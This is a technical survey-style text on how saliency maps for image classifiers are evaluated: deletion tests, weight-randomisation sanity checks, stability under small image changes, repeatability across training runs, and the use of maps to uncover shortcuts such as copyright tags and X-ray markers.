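Suppose the scores for "husky", "Shih-tzu" and "cat" are 8, 6 and 4, which gives "husky" a probability of 87%. Covering the fur changes the scores to 4, 2 and 4, and covering the ears changes them to 7, 6.5 and 4. The probability of "husky" falls to 47% without the fur but only to 60% without the ears. However, the husky's lead over the Shih-tzu stays at 2 when the fur is covered and shrinks to 0.5 when the ears are covered. An ordinary deletion test would give a better result to a map that marks the fur than to one that marks the ears,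 even if the user had asked what distinguishes the two breeds.

Elisha and colleagues propose four measures for such questions and apply them to ten methods. All four still alter the image, so the problem with the fill also applies to them.

Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) go further in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*. They conclude from their experiments that existing evaluations don't allow a fair or meaningful comparison of saliency maps, because these evaluations rest on implicit assumptions. That conclusion is too sweeping if the assumptions are made explicit. For example, the attention mask separated real maps from a random ranking in the breast scans, which is a meaningful result about one network and one way of removing patches.

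### What a deletion score supports

A deletion score compares pixel rankings under stated conditions. For example, it can show that a network's probability for "husky" falls faster when map A's top-ranked pixels are replaced with an interpolated fill than when map B's are. An area under the deletion curve of, say, 0.12 means little without a random ranking for reference, and that ranking should remove pieces of similar size and shape because removing blocks lowers the probability more than removing scattered pixels.

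The insertion score doesn't prove that the network didn't use an unmarked region. In the max(a, b) example, a map that marks only a gets the best possible score, even though the network would have given the same label from b alone. The score also doesn't prove that the marked region contains the object or the disease.

The direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is more informative about a single cue, such as the copyright tag, than a score averaged over whole maps. If painting over the tag in many horse pictures rarely changes the label, the network may still use the tag, because the horse may provide the same evidence. The researcher should therefore also add the tag to pictures of other things and check whether the network calls them horses.

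## Whether a map depends on what the model has learned

A deletion test alters the image, but researchers can also keep the image and replace the network with one that has learned nothing useful. If the saliency map stays the same, it can't reflect what the original network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two randomisation tests on this idea and found that some popular maps hardly changed.

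### Random weights and random labels

For the first test, they took a trained network and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer or block at a time. They started at the layer that computes the class scores and worked down towards the pixels. After each step they computed a new map of the same image and compared it with the original. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained.

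The second test uses a network trained from scratch on shuffled labels, so one picture of a shoe may be labelled "shirt" and the next "bag". No rule connects the images with their labels, so the network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but on new images the networks did no better than guessing. If a map depends on what distinguishes a shoe from a shirt, it should look different for these networks than for one trained on the correct labels.

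The researchers randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, in 17 steps. They ran both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing, some convolutional and some with only dense layers. They compared maps by the rank correlation of their pixels, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it with and without the signs of the attributions. For photographs, they also measured visual likeness with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small windows of the two maps, and with a comparison of edge directions. As a check, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures were close to 0.

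| Method | Weights randomised from the top | Network trained on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | some change, but most of the digit stays marked |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | signs scrambled, outline of the object stays | signs change, digit stays visible |

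Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, also stayed the same when the weights were randomised. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the signed values of the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. In maps of absolute values, however, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several more randomisation steps.

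Measured by structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps of photographs stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did, so the conclusion about Grad-CAM depends on the measure. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced part of the guided backpropagation result to a bug in the original code, which kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. When they randomised the last layer in their own version, the maps were still identical.

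### Why the object stays visible

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image without using a classifier or training data. The output looked strikingly like some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Because the edges of a bird lie on the bird, a viewer who already knows the label can easily mistake them for the reason the classifier chose it.

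The gradient map of a convolutional network can show an image's edges even if the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient map shows each pixel's slope, which is the rate at which the network's output changes with that pixel's brightness. The slope depends only on which nearby filter positions are on, meaning that the filter's result there is positive. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but different at an edge. Take a single row of pixels with brightness 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right, and an arbitrary, untrained filter that adds −1 times the left neighbour, 0.5 times the pixel and 1 times the right neighbour. Away from the edge, every position is on and every slope is 0.5. The two positions at the edge are off, which makes the slopes of the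 four nearest pixels 1.5, 1, −1 and −0.5, so the edge stands out in the gradient map.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients have another source of outlines, because the first multiplies by the image and the second by the image's difference from a baseline. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, with the last two belonging to a white digit. A trained network has the slopes (3, −2, 1, 2) and a random one has (1, 4, −2, −1). The products are (0, 0, 0.5, 2) for the trained network and (0, 0, −1, −1) for the random one. The digit's attributions are negative in the random network, but a map of absolute values still shows the same two pixels on a black background.

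Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this by leaving the multiplication out of Integrated Gradients. The maps of an Inception network then looked random from the third randomised layer on, and their structural similarity to the originals was about half that of the ordinary version. On a language model that classified sentences, the maps from both versions changed. There the program adds up many numbers for each word, so positive and negative values cancel and no outline survives. The slopes in Integrated Gradients therefore depend on the trained weights, but the brightness of the map alone may mostly reflect the photograph.

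### Rules that lose the last layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in several methods that replace the gradient with their own rules for the backward pass, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). One widely used LRP rule divides the score at each layer in proportion to the positive contributions only, so it never passes on a negative number.

Suppose each layer has two units. In every layer, the first unit passes 70% of its share of the score to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The whole score starts on the first unit for "cat" and on the second for "dog".

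| Layers passed | Shares for "cat" | Shares for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers the two maps are practically the same. Each step mixes the shares with positive weights, which brings the possible results closer together, and no step separates them. The rule multiplies a chain of matrices without negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the product approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix gives the same list of numbers for every starting point, apart from a common factor, which programs remove when they rescale the map. The last layers decide the label, but they can then no longer affect the map, which depends only on the image and the earlier layers.

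For 200 photographs, these rules produced nearly the same map for the correct class as for a randomly chosen one, with a structural similarity close to 1. The other methods' maps scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because photographs in the usual collections show a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights a plausible area. DeepLIFT was the only method with modified rules that passed. It lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and when the researchers removed that feature, it failed too.

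Guided backpropagation fails for another reason, because it sets negative slopes to zero at each ReLU. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, analyse a network with random weights and one very wide hidden layer. A unit switches on when the weighted sum of the pixels is positive, so its weights point at least slightly in the direction of the image. Adding up the weights of many such units cancels their random differences and leaves the image. In the ordinary gradient, about half of these weights enter with a minus sign, so the image cancels too. Guided backpropagation drops the negative half and returns approximately the image. The proof also covers the LRP rule above, unlike the earlier analysis, which found that guided backpropagation partially reconstructs the image.

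Zheng and colleagues propose that such maps show the information from the image that the network uses in its decision. This is hard to accept without further evidence, because under their own theorem even a network that has learned nothing produces the picture.

### The task and the network affect the result

A map may also stay the same because both networks respond to the same part of the image. The images of handwritten digits in the original tests contain nothing else, so even an untrained network can hardly respond to anything but the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task therefore confounds the comparison, and that photographs with one centred object may have a similar effect.

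One study used tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image. In one task, each image contained two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on one photograph, which always came from a first group of five classes, while the other came from a second group. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown, its guided backpropagation maps marked only the espresso, while the maps of a random network marked both photographs. The plain gradient gave the same result. In another task, a digit shared the image with a rectangle or a circle, and the maps marked whichever of the two the network had learned to classify.

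Guided backpropagation meets this standard. The evidence is a set of example images without a similarity score, but the difference is easy to see. This doesn't refute Sixt and colleagues, because Yona and Greenfeld compared the trained network with entirely different ones and did not randomise it from the top. A map can depend on the early layers, which may learn to suppress the baboon, without depending on the layer that distinguishes "espresso" from "banana".

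The network's architecture also matters. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised the weights of three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They judged by eye how much the maps of 15 images changed, scoring the change out of 7. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. It scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLU units for it to modify, so it returns the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the maps developed a checkerboard pattern, which also raised their structural similarity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists guided backpropagation in 2026 as a method that "fails the sanity checks", but such a statement is incomplete unless it names the network and the task.

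### Noise gets the best score

Many papers use the weight test to rank methods, on the assumption that a bigger change is better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that random noise would win. Structural similarity contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two identical maps give 1. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about 0, so with variances of 0.04 and C = 0.0009 the factor is only 0.01. A method that drew a fresh random picture each time would appear extremely sensitive to the weights. Raw gradients of deep networks resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues think this is part of why they do so well.

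A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random. If the trained early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no weights above them can make those pixels matter. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose ten units are each ten times as active as ten others, and all twenty get random weights with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total has about a 3% chance of exceeding it. So the map will probably stay brightest where the early layers responded most.

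Some networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, a ResNet-34, its 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. A saliency map that changed a lot would therefore have misrepresented the network, which had hardly changed.

They then ranked the methods with an occlusion test on 1,000 photographs, replacing the 30 highest-rated patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than those three when the weights were random. Occlusion is an imperfect test, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking in the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues. Still, there is no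 good reason to prefer the method whose map changes most when the weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to decide whether randomisation has any effect on the map. They also suggest leaving out pixels to which the early layers don't respond, and the part of the map that runs through skip connections, but they concede that this would have to be adjusted for each architecture.

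### What a pass establishes

A map that passes the weight test depends on the network's weights, but it may still mark the wrong places. Suppose someone flips every gradient map from left to right. Randomizing the weights changes the flipped maps exactly as much as the correct ones, because flipping the maps from before and after randomization leaves their rank correlation the same. The flipped maps would pass the test but put the evidence on the wrong side of the image.

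Grad-CAM and the plain gradient both passed the original tests, but in the experiments with the disconnected strip and with BlockMNIST, they highlighted parts of the image that the network did not need.

People nevertheless treat passing the randomisation test as evidence of more than a map's dependence on what the model has learned. Jeanneret and colleagues randomised the weights of their modified vision transformer, in which the score is an exact sum of patch contributions. The correlations between the maps before and after stayed below 0.5, and they concluded that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". The exact sum supports that conclusion much better than the low correlations, which noise would also have produced. Ordinary vision transformers have no such sum, so the result doesn't show that their attention maps are reliable.

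Failing the test can be more informative, depending on which layers were randomized. If a map stays the same after someone randomizes the layer that computes the class scores, it cannot explain why the model scored "husky" above "Shih-tzu". It might still be useful for purposes that don't involve choosing between classes. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where the disease affects the whole brain and simple local features may be enough to predict it. Adebayo and colleagues likewise reject a method only for tasks that require the sensitivity it lacks.

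## How maps respond to small changes in the image

Researchers can also test a saliency map without randomising the network, by changing the image so slightly that the label stays the same. The map should stay nearly the same when neither the image nor the prediction has changed much. When someone shifts or flips the image, the map should move with the object. It should also change when the prediction comes to depend on different evidence.

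These demands can conflict. A map that is the same grey rectangle for every image is perfectly stable but useless as an explanation. A useful map sometimes has to change abruptly after a small change in the image. For the earlier two-region score max(a, b), with a = 0.51 and b = 0.50, the slopes are (1, 0), because only a affects the score. If a falls to 0.49, the score drops by only 0.01, but the slopes become (0, 1), so a map that still highlighted the first region would be wrong.

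Whether a map should move with the object also depends on the classifier. A linear classifier has the same gradient map for every image, so its map should stay the same when the object moves.

### The same label with a different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes that people can't see and that alter the map as much as possible without changing the label. They took 512 correctly classified photographs and changed each pixel value by at most 8 of the usual 256 levels. One search lowered the attributions of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third drew the map towards a chosen region. In a photograph of a truck, the third search moved the focus to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

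A control experiment raised or lowered every pixel by 8 levels at random. The 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after this change overlapped by less than 30% on average, whether the map came from the gradient, DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients. Changes found by deliberate search altered the ranking far more. Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three methods.

The 30% figure makes the maps look less stable than they are, because it counts only exact pixel matches. A map whose bright spots all moved by one pixel could score close to zero. Two unrelated maps of a 224-by-224-pixel image would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The control is therefore a reason not to rely on single pixels, and the deliberate searches show that whole regions can also mislead if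 someone has tampered with the image.

They attribute this to the network rather than the maps. The gradient gives the correct slopes at both images, and the slopes differ because the network is fragile.

### Why the gradient turns

For a small change δ in the image, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ. Here H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how fast each slope changes as each pixel changes. In a linear model H is zero, so nothing can disturb the gradient map. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse the next simplest case, S = g(w·x), where g is a curve. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each slope changes by the fraction

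ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) × g″/g′.

The sum grows with the number of pixels, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. This fits their finding that small photographs were harder to disturb than large ones. But the fraction is the same for every pixel, so in this model the entire map brightens or dims without changing the pixels' ranking. Changing the ranking requires a network whose units bend in different places, as in the max(a, b) example.

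*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019) describes the effect geometrically. All the images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, just as it is to the decision boundary. A step along a flat surface changes neither the score nor the gradient's direction. If the surface bends sharply, even a short step turns the gradient, though the score stays the same.

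A two-pixel score with a ripple, like the one Srinivas and Fleuret used, shows how small the bend can be:

S = x₁ + 0.01 sin(300x₂).

The ripple's slope, 3 cos(300x₂), varies between −3 and 3. At x₂ = 0 the gradient is (1, 3), so pixel 2 looks three times as important as pixel 1. At x₂ = 0.005, little more than one brightness level away, the gradient is (1, 0.2), although the score has risen by only 0.01.

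For a smooth network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × D(p, q),

where h is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and q are two images with the same score, and λ is the strongest curvature of the surface nearby. D is the distance between the images along the surface. In the example, λ is 900. If the surface is folded, D can be much longer than the straight line between the images, so two nearly identical pictures can have very different maps. A ReLU network's surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound gives no protection at all.

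In one set of experiments, an optimiser adjusted one photograph until its map resembled that of another, so that a picture of a dog, for example, ended up with the map of a cat. The experiments covered 100 images with each of six methods, including guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. Every label stayed the same, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001. The theorem covers only the gradient, so the evidence for the other methods is experimental. Random noise probably changes the maps less because the surface curves clearly in only a few directions, as Fawzi and colleagues found for decision boundaries.

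### Smoothing

The bound suggests a remedy, which is to reduce the curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues leave the classifier alone but compute the map from a copy in which each ReLU is replaced with the softplus function,

(1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)).

A large β keeps the ReLU's corner almost sharp, and a smaller β rounds it more. The curvature is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights, so halving β halves the limit on how much the map can change. For the unit max(0, x₁ − 0.5), the slope jumps from 0 to 1 between brightness 0.49 and 0.51. Over the same range, it rises from 0.27 to 0.73 with β = 100, and only from 0.475 to 0.525 with β = 10. In the experiments, lowering β restored the original maps for manipulated images.

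SmoothGrad has a similar effect. For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that their softplus smoothing equals the average gradient under a particular bell-shaped noise. In the rippled score, averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shrinks the slope for pixel 2 from at most 3 to at most 0.03, and the curvature from 900 to about 10. SmoothGrad needs many runs of the network, while softplus needs one. Someone who knows about the smoothing can still attack the smoothed map, but both kinds of smoothed map resisted attacks much better than the original. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a guarantee that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the certified map.

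If the real network has a steep ripple, the smoothed map hides it. This matters to someone studying the network's weaknesses, but hardly to someone whose camera noise is larger than the ripple's width. Networks still differ after smoothing. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tested gradient and attention maps and found that their robustness after smoothing usually correlated with their robustness before it.

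### A constant added to every image

A map can also change when only the image's encoding changes. Some programs store black as 0 and white as 1, and others store black as −1 and white as 0. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two networks for handwritten digits, one for each encoding. The second network receives every image with a constant m added, and its first layer cancels the constant by using the bias b − w·m instead of b. Both networks give the same output for every digit and have the same slopes, so the researchers argue that a reliable map should also be the same for both.

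In the two-pixel classifier, setting m = −1 changes the image (0.8, 0.3) to (−0.2, −0.7). The score difference becomes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, which still equals 0.8, and the gradient is still (2, −1). But gradient times input changes from (1.6, −0.3) to (−0.4, 0.7), so both signs reverse.

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern with the digits. The gradient and guided backpropagation passed, while gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline failed. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline passed as long as the constant was the same for every pixel. When the constant was a faint drawing of a cat, a cat appeared in the Integrated Gradients map of a digit with either baseline. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it averaged.

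The new values, (−0.4, 0.7), are the same as the contributions measured earlier from a white image, because zero stands for white in the new encoding. The map therefore still describes the network correctly, but it now compares the image with a white one. Tan (2022) makes this reply in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, and considers it unfair that the black baseline moves with the encoding while the zero baseline does not. When Tan moved the zero baseline by the same amount as the images, the map stayed the same.

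Tan reports that moving the baseline did not restore the map when the constant added to the image was patterned. But if the image, the baseline and the network all shift by the same pattern, the slopes along the path and the difference between each pixel's baseline and image values stay the same, so the map should too. The failure probably comes from how the test was run.

The cat has a similar explanation. A uniform baseline in the shifted encoding corresponds to a cat-shaped one in the original. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, so a cat-shaped baseline is unsuitable. The experiments are still a useful warning, since "zero baseline" can mean black in one program and white or the average colour in another.

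### Flips, brightness and blur

The COSE metric of Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE*, tests maps with changes that occur in ordinary photographs, such as flips, small rotations, blur and differences in brightness. The networks had seen such changes in training. The metric has two parts:

- Consistency is the average structural similarity between the maps before and after a change that leaves the label the same. If the change was a flip or a shift, the program reverses it in the second map before comparing.
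- Sensitivity is the average of 1 minus the structural similarity when the label does change, either because of the image or because the map comes from an earlier stage of training.

COSE combines consistency and sensitivity as 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity). A map that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. A map made of fresh random noise each time also scores close to 0, because its consistency is close to 0.

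Daroya and colleagues compared seven saliency methods on five datasets. Grad-CAM had the best overall score, 64.66%, ahead of Integrated Gradients at 61.33% and SmoothGrad at 57.94%. But Grad-CAM did badly where classes differ only in detail. On a ResNet-50 that distinguished 200 bird species, it scored 44.01%, compared with 60.05% for Integrated Gradients. The researchers attribute this to the broad areas Grad-CAM marks. Larger changes in colour or blur made the maps less consistent, while larger rotations and shifts made little difference.

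The predicted label is only a rough sign of whether the evidence has changed. In one example, a network mistook an altered picture of a flamingo for an ibis. It may have used the same part of the bird for both answers. If so, the saliency map should have stayed the same, but COSE would penalise it for doing so. COSE can also penalise a map that correctly changes. For example, a blur might make a copyright tag unreadable, so that a network that had relied on the tag now uses the horse itself, while the label stays the same.

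Daroya and colleagues also report higher average COSE scores for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. A newer benchmark is less favourable to transformers. For *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods to eight networks and measured, among other things, the largest change in a map under slight disturbances. Grad-CAM and its relatives were much less robust on transformers whose patches all attend to each other. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the transformers' advantage in COSE came mainly from sensitivity, and Grad-CAM methods were more consistent on convolutional networks in that study too.

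Attention rollout was consistently stable in the newer benchmark but located objects poorly. It ignores the class scores, so it should change less than a class-specific map. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that method rankings established on convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

Unlike smoothing, which changes how a map is computed, training can change the slopes themselves. Adversarial training, for example, produces sparser gradient maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces this to a hidden penalty on the slopes. Suppose the training loss has the slopes 2 and −1 for two pixels, and each pixel may change by 0.01. The worst change raises the loss by 0.01 × (2 + 1) = 0.03. Training against this change therefore penalises the sum of the absolute slopes, and penalties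 of this kind are known to push many values to zero.

Sparser maps aren't stable by every measure. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained some networks normally, some adversarially, and some adversarially with an extra block that adds blurred copies of the feature maps. The table shows their results for gradient maps. Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores, and lower values mean more stable maps.

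| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Clothing | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Small photographs | sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Small photographs | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette photographs | sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette photographs | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

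Adversarial training made the maps more stable when the researchers added noise to the image, but it worsened relative output stability (ROS) on all three datasets. Part of this may come from how ROS is calculated, which is by dividing the change in the map by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training makes the scores change less, so the ratio can rise even if the map changes no more than before. The blurring block recovered most of the loss in ROS on two datasets but almost none on the small photographs. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the first two datasets and by 25 on ImageNette.

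A gentler approach rewards the network during training for maps that flip when the image is flipped. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that this made the maps of two vision transformers considerably more stable but the models slightly less accurate. Insertion and deletion scores also improved, whereas a similar reward in the brain-scan study made the deletion score worse.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows in theory that someone can train a model to produce misleading saliency maps.

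### Training the same network again

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce models with similar accuracy but different saliency maps. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, measured this for eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. They trained one architecture twice and a second architecture once, then compared the maps by structural similarity. The most repeatable method was XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over segments of the image.

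| Comparison | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, same architecture | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| XRAI, different architectures | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| SmoothGrad, same architecture | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Networks trained to mark the disease | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The last row shows how closely two networks agreed after being trained with regions marked by people. This is a demanding comparison for the classifiers, which were trained without marked regions.

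Some of the repeatability that put XRAI first probably comes from its segments, which depend on the image and not on the network. When Arun and colleagues replaced all the trained weights with random ones, XRAI's map of an X-ray still resembled the original map more than XRAI maps of two different X-rays resembled each other.

Other medical studies found large differences. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* trained networks to detect glaucoma on five different portions of the data. For two of the four architectures, the median correlations between the networks' maps were generally between 0 and 0.25. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, five training runs on chest X-rays differed only in their starting weights, yet the overlap between the maps' peaks and the regions marked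 by experts varied substantially.

The same is true of vision transformers. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) describes three training runs on the same data that each ended in a different pattern, which it classes as aligned, inverted and unexplainable.

Two networks' saliency maps for the same image can differ for two reasons. The networks may use different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two models need not have the same explanation. Or the networks may behave alike while their slopes fluctuate. Comparing the maps can't distinguish these causes, but altering the region where they differ and running both networks on the altered image can. If both scores fall equally, the networks respond alike to that change even though their maps differ.

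Comparisons between saliency maps are more stable when they use whole regions of the image instead of single pixels. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how models rank these regions. The correlations between the rankings remained stable across random seeds, even though the individual maps varied.

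## Using maps to find out what a model relies on

Researchers often compute saliency maps to check whether a classifier uses a shortcut. Test accuracy seldom reveals one, because test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same cue. People compare such classifiers with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face. Watching where Hans looked could only have raised the suspicion that he relied on faces, which was confirmed by hiding them. Saliency maps have led researchers to several shortcuts, and in the best-documented cases they also changed the cue to see what happened.

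### The copyright tag on the horses

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a convolutional network with a linear SVM on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes that was for years a standard test for classifiers. The SVM worked on Fisher vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the small local patterns in an image. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the SVM. Average precision is 100% if a classifier ranks every horse picture above all the others.

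Maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse for the network, but for the SVM nearly all of the highlighted area was in the bottom-left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag. The SVM's average map over a sample of horse pictures also highlighted that corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, report that about a fifth of the horse pictures have such a tag, in both the training and test sets. The tag therefore helped the SVM on the test as well.

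Editing pictures confirmed that the SVM relied on the tag. Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the SVM from recognising the horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. In a picture made to show a sports car on a green meadow, the SVM correctly found no horse, but adding the tag made it detect one. The meadow was in both versions, so the tag caused the change, although it might have had less effect on a car in a city street. These are individual examples, so they don't establish how often the tag decides the label.

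The tag can't explain most of the SVM's success with horses, because four-fifths of the horse pictures have no tag. Many of the untagged pictures come from riding tournaments, and their maps marked the hurdles. The SVM also recognised boats largely by the water below them. Sails were evidence against "boat" where they covered the horizon, and the SVM labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the classifiers partly to the SVM's input, which has separate features for eight areas of the picture. This makes it easy for the SVM to learn a mark that always appears in the same corner. The network had also trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, so it already had features for recognising animals.

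### Snow behind the wolves

The LIME paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether people notice a shortcut when they see maps. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

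They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's maps and answered again.

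| Students who | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no students answered twice without seeing the maps, so part of it may come from looking at the pictures a second time. Twelve students suspected the background before seeing the maps, perhaps because the two mistakes suggested it. The study also used only a bad classifier, so it can't show whether the maps would also have lowered trust in a good one.

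Another experiment in the same paper used two text classifiers. One was more accurate on the test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on newly collected web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). People who compared explanations of the two were good at choosing the one that did better on the new pages. This is better evidence that explanations help people choose between models, but these explanations highlighted words, not regions of an image.

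### Markers on chest X-rays

Many of the classifiers that researchers built in 2020 to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays learned from positive images in one collection and negative images in another. This created an accidental shortcut, because any difference between the collections predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks did well on new images from these two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

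The researchers looked for other explanations of the loss. Simpler models did not generalise any better. Some of the Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs in their X-rays, but the loss remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. These letters differed in style between the two collections. The maps also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart.

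DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative collection lowered them. Because any pasted patch can disturb a network, as the deletion tests with visible holes showed, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top border of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

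The researchers also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label. Unlike swapping only the markers, this method can't isolate the effect of any one feature, because the generators changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders.

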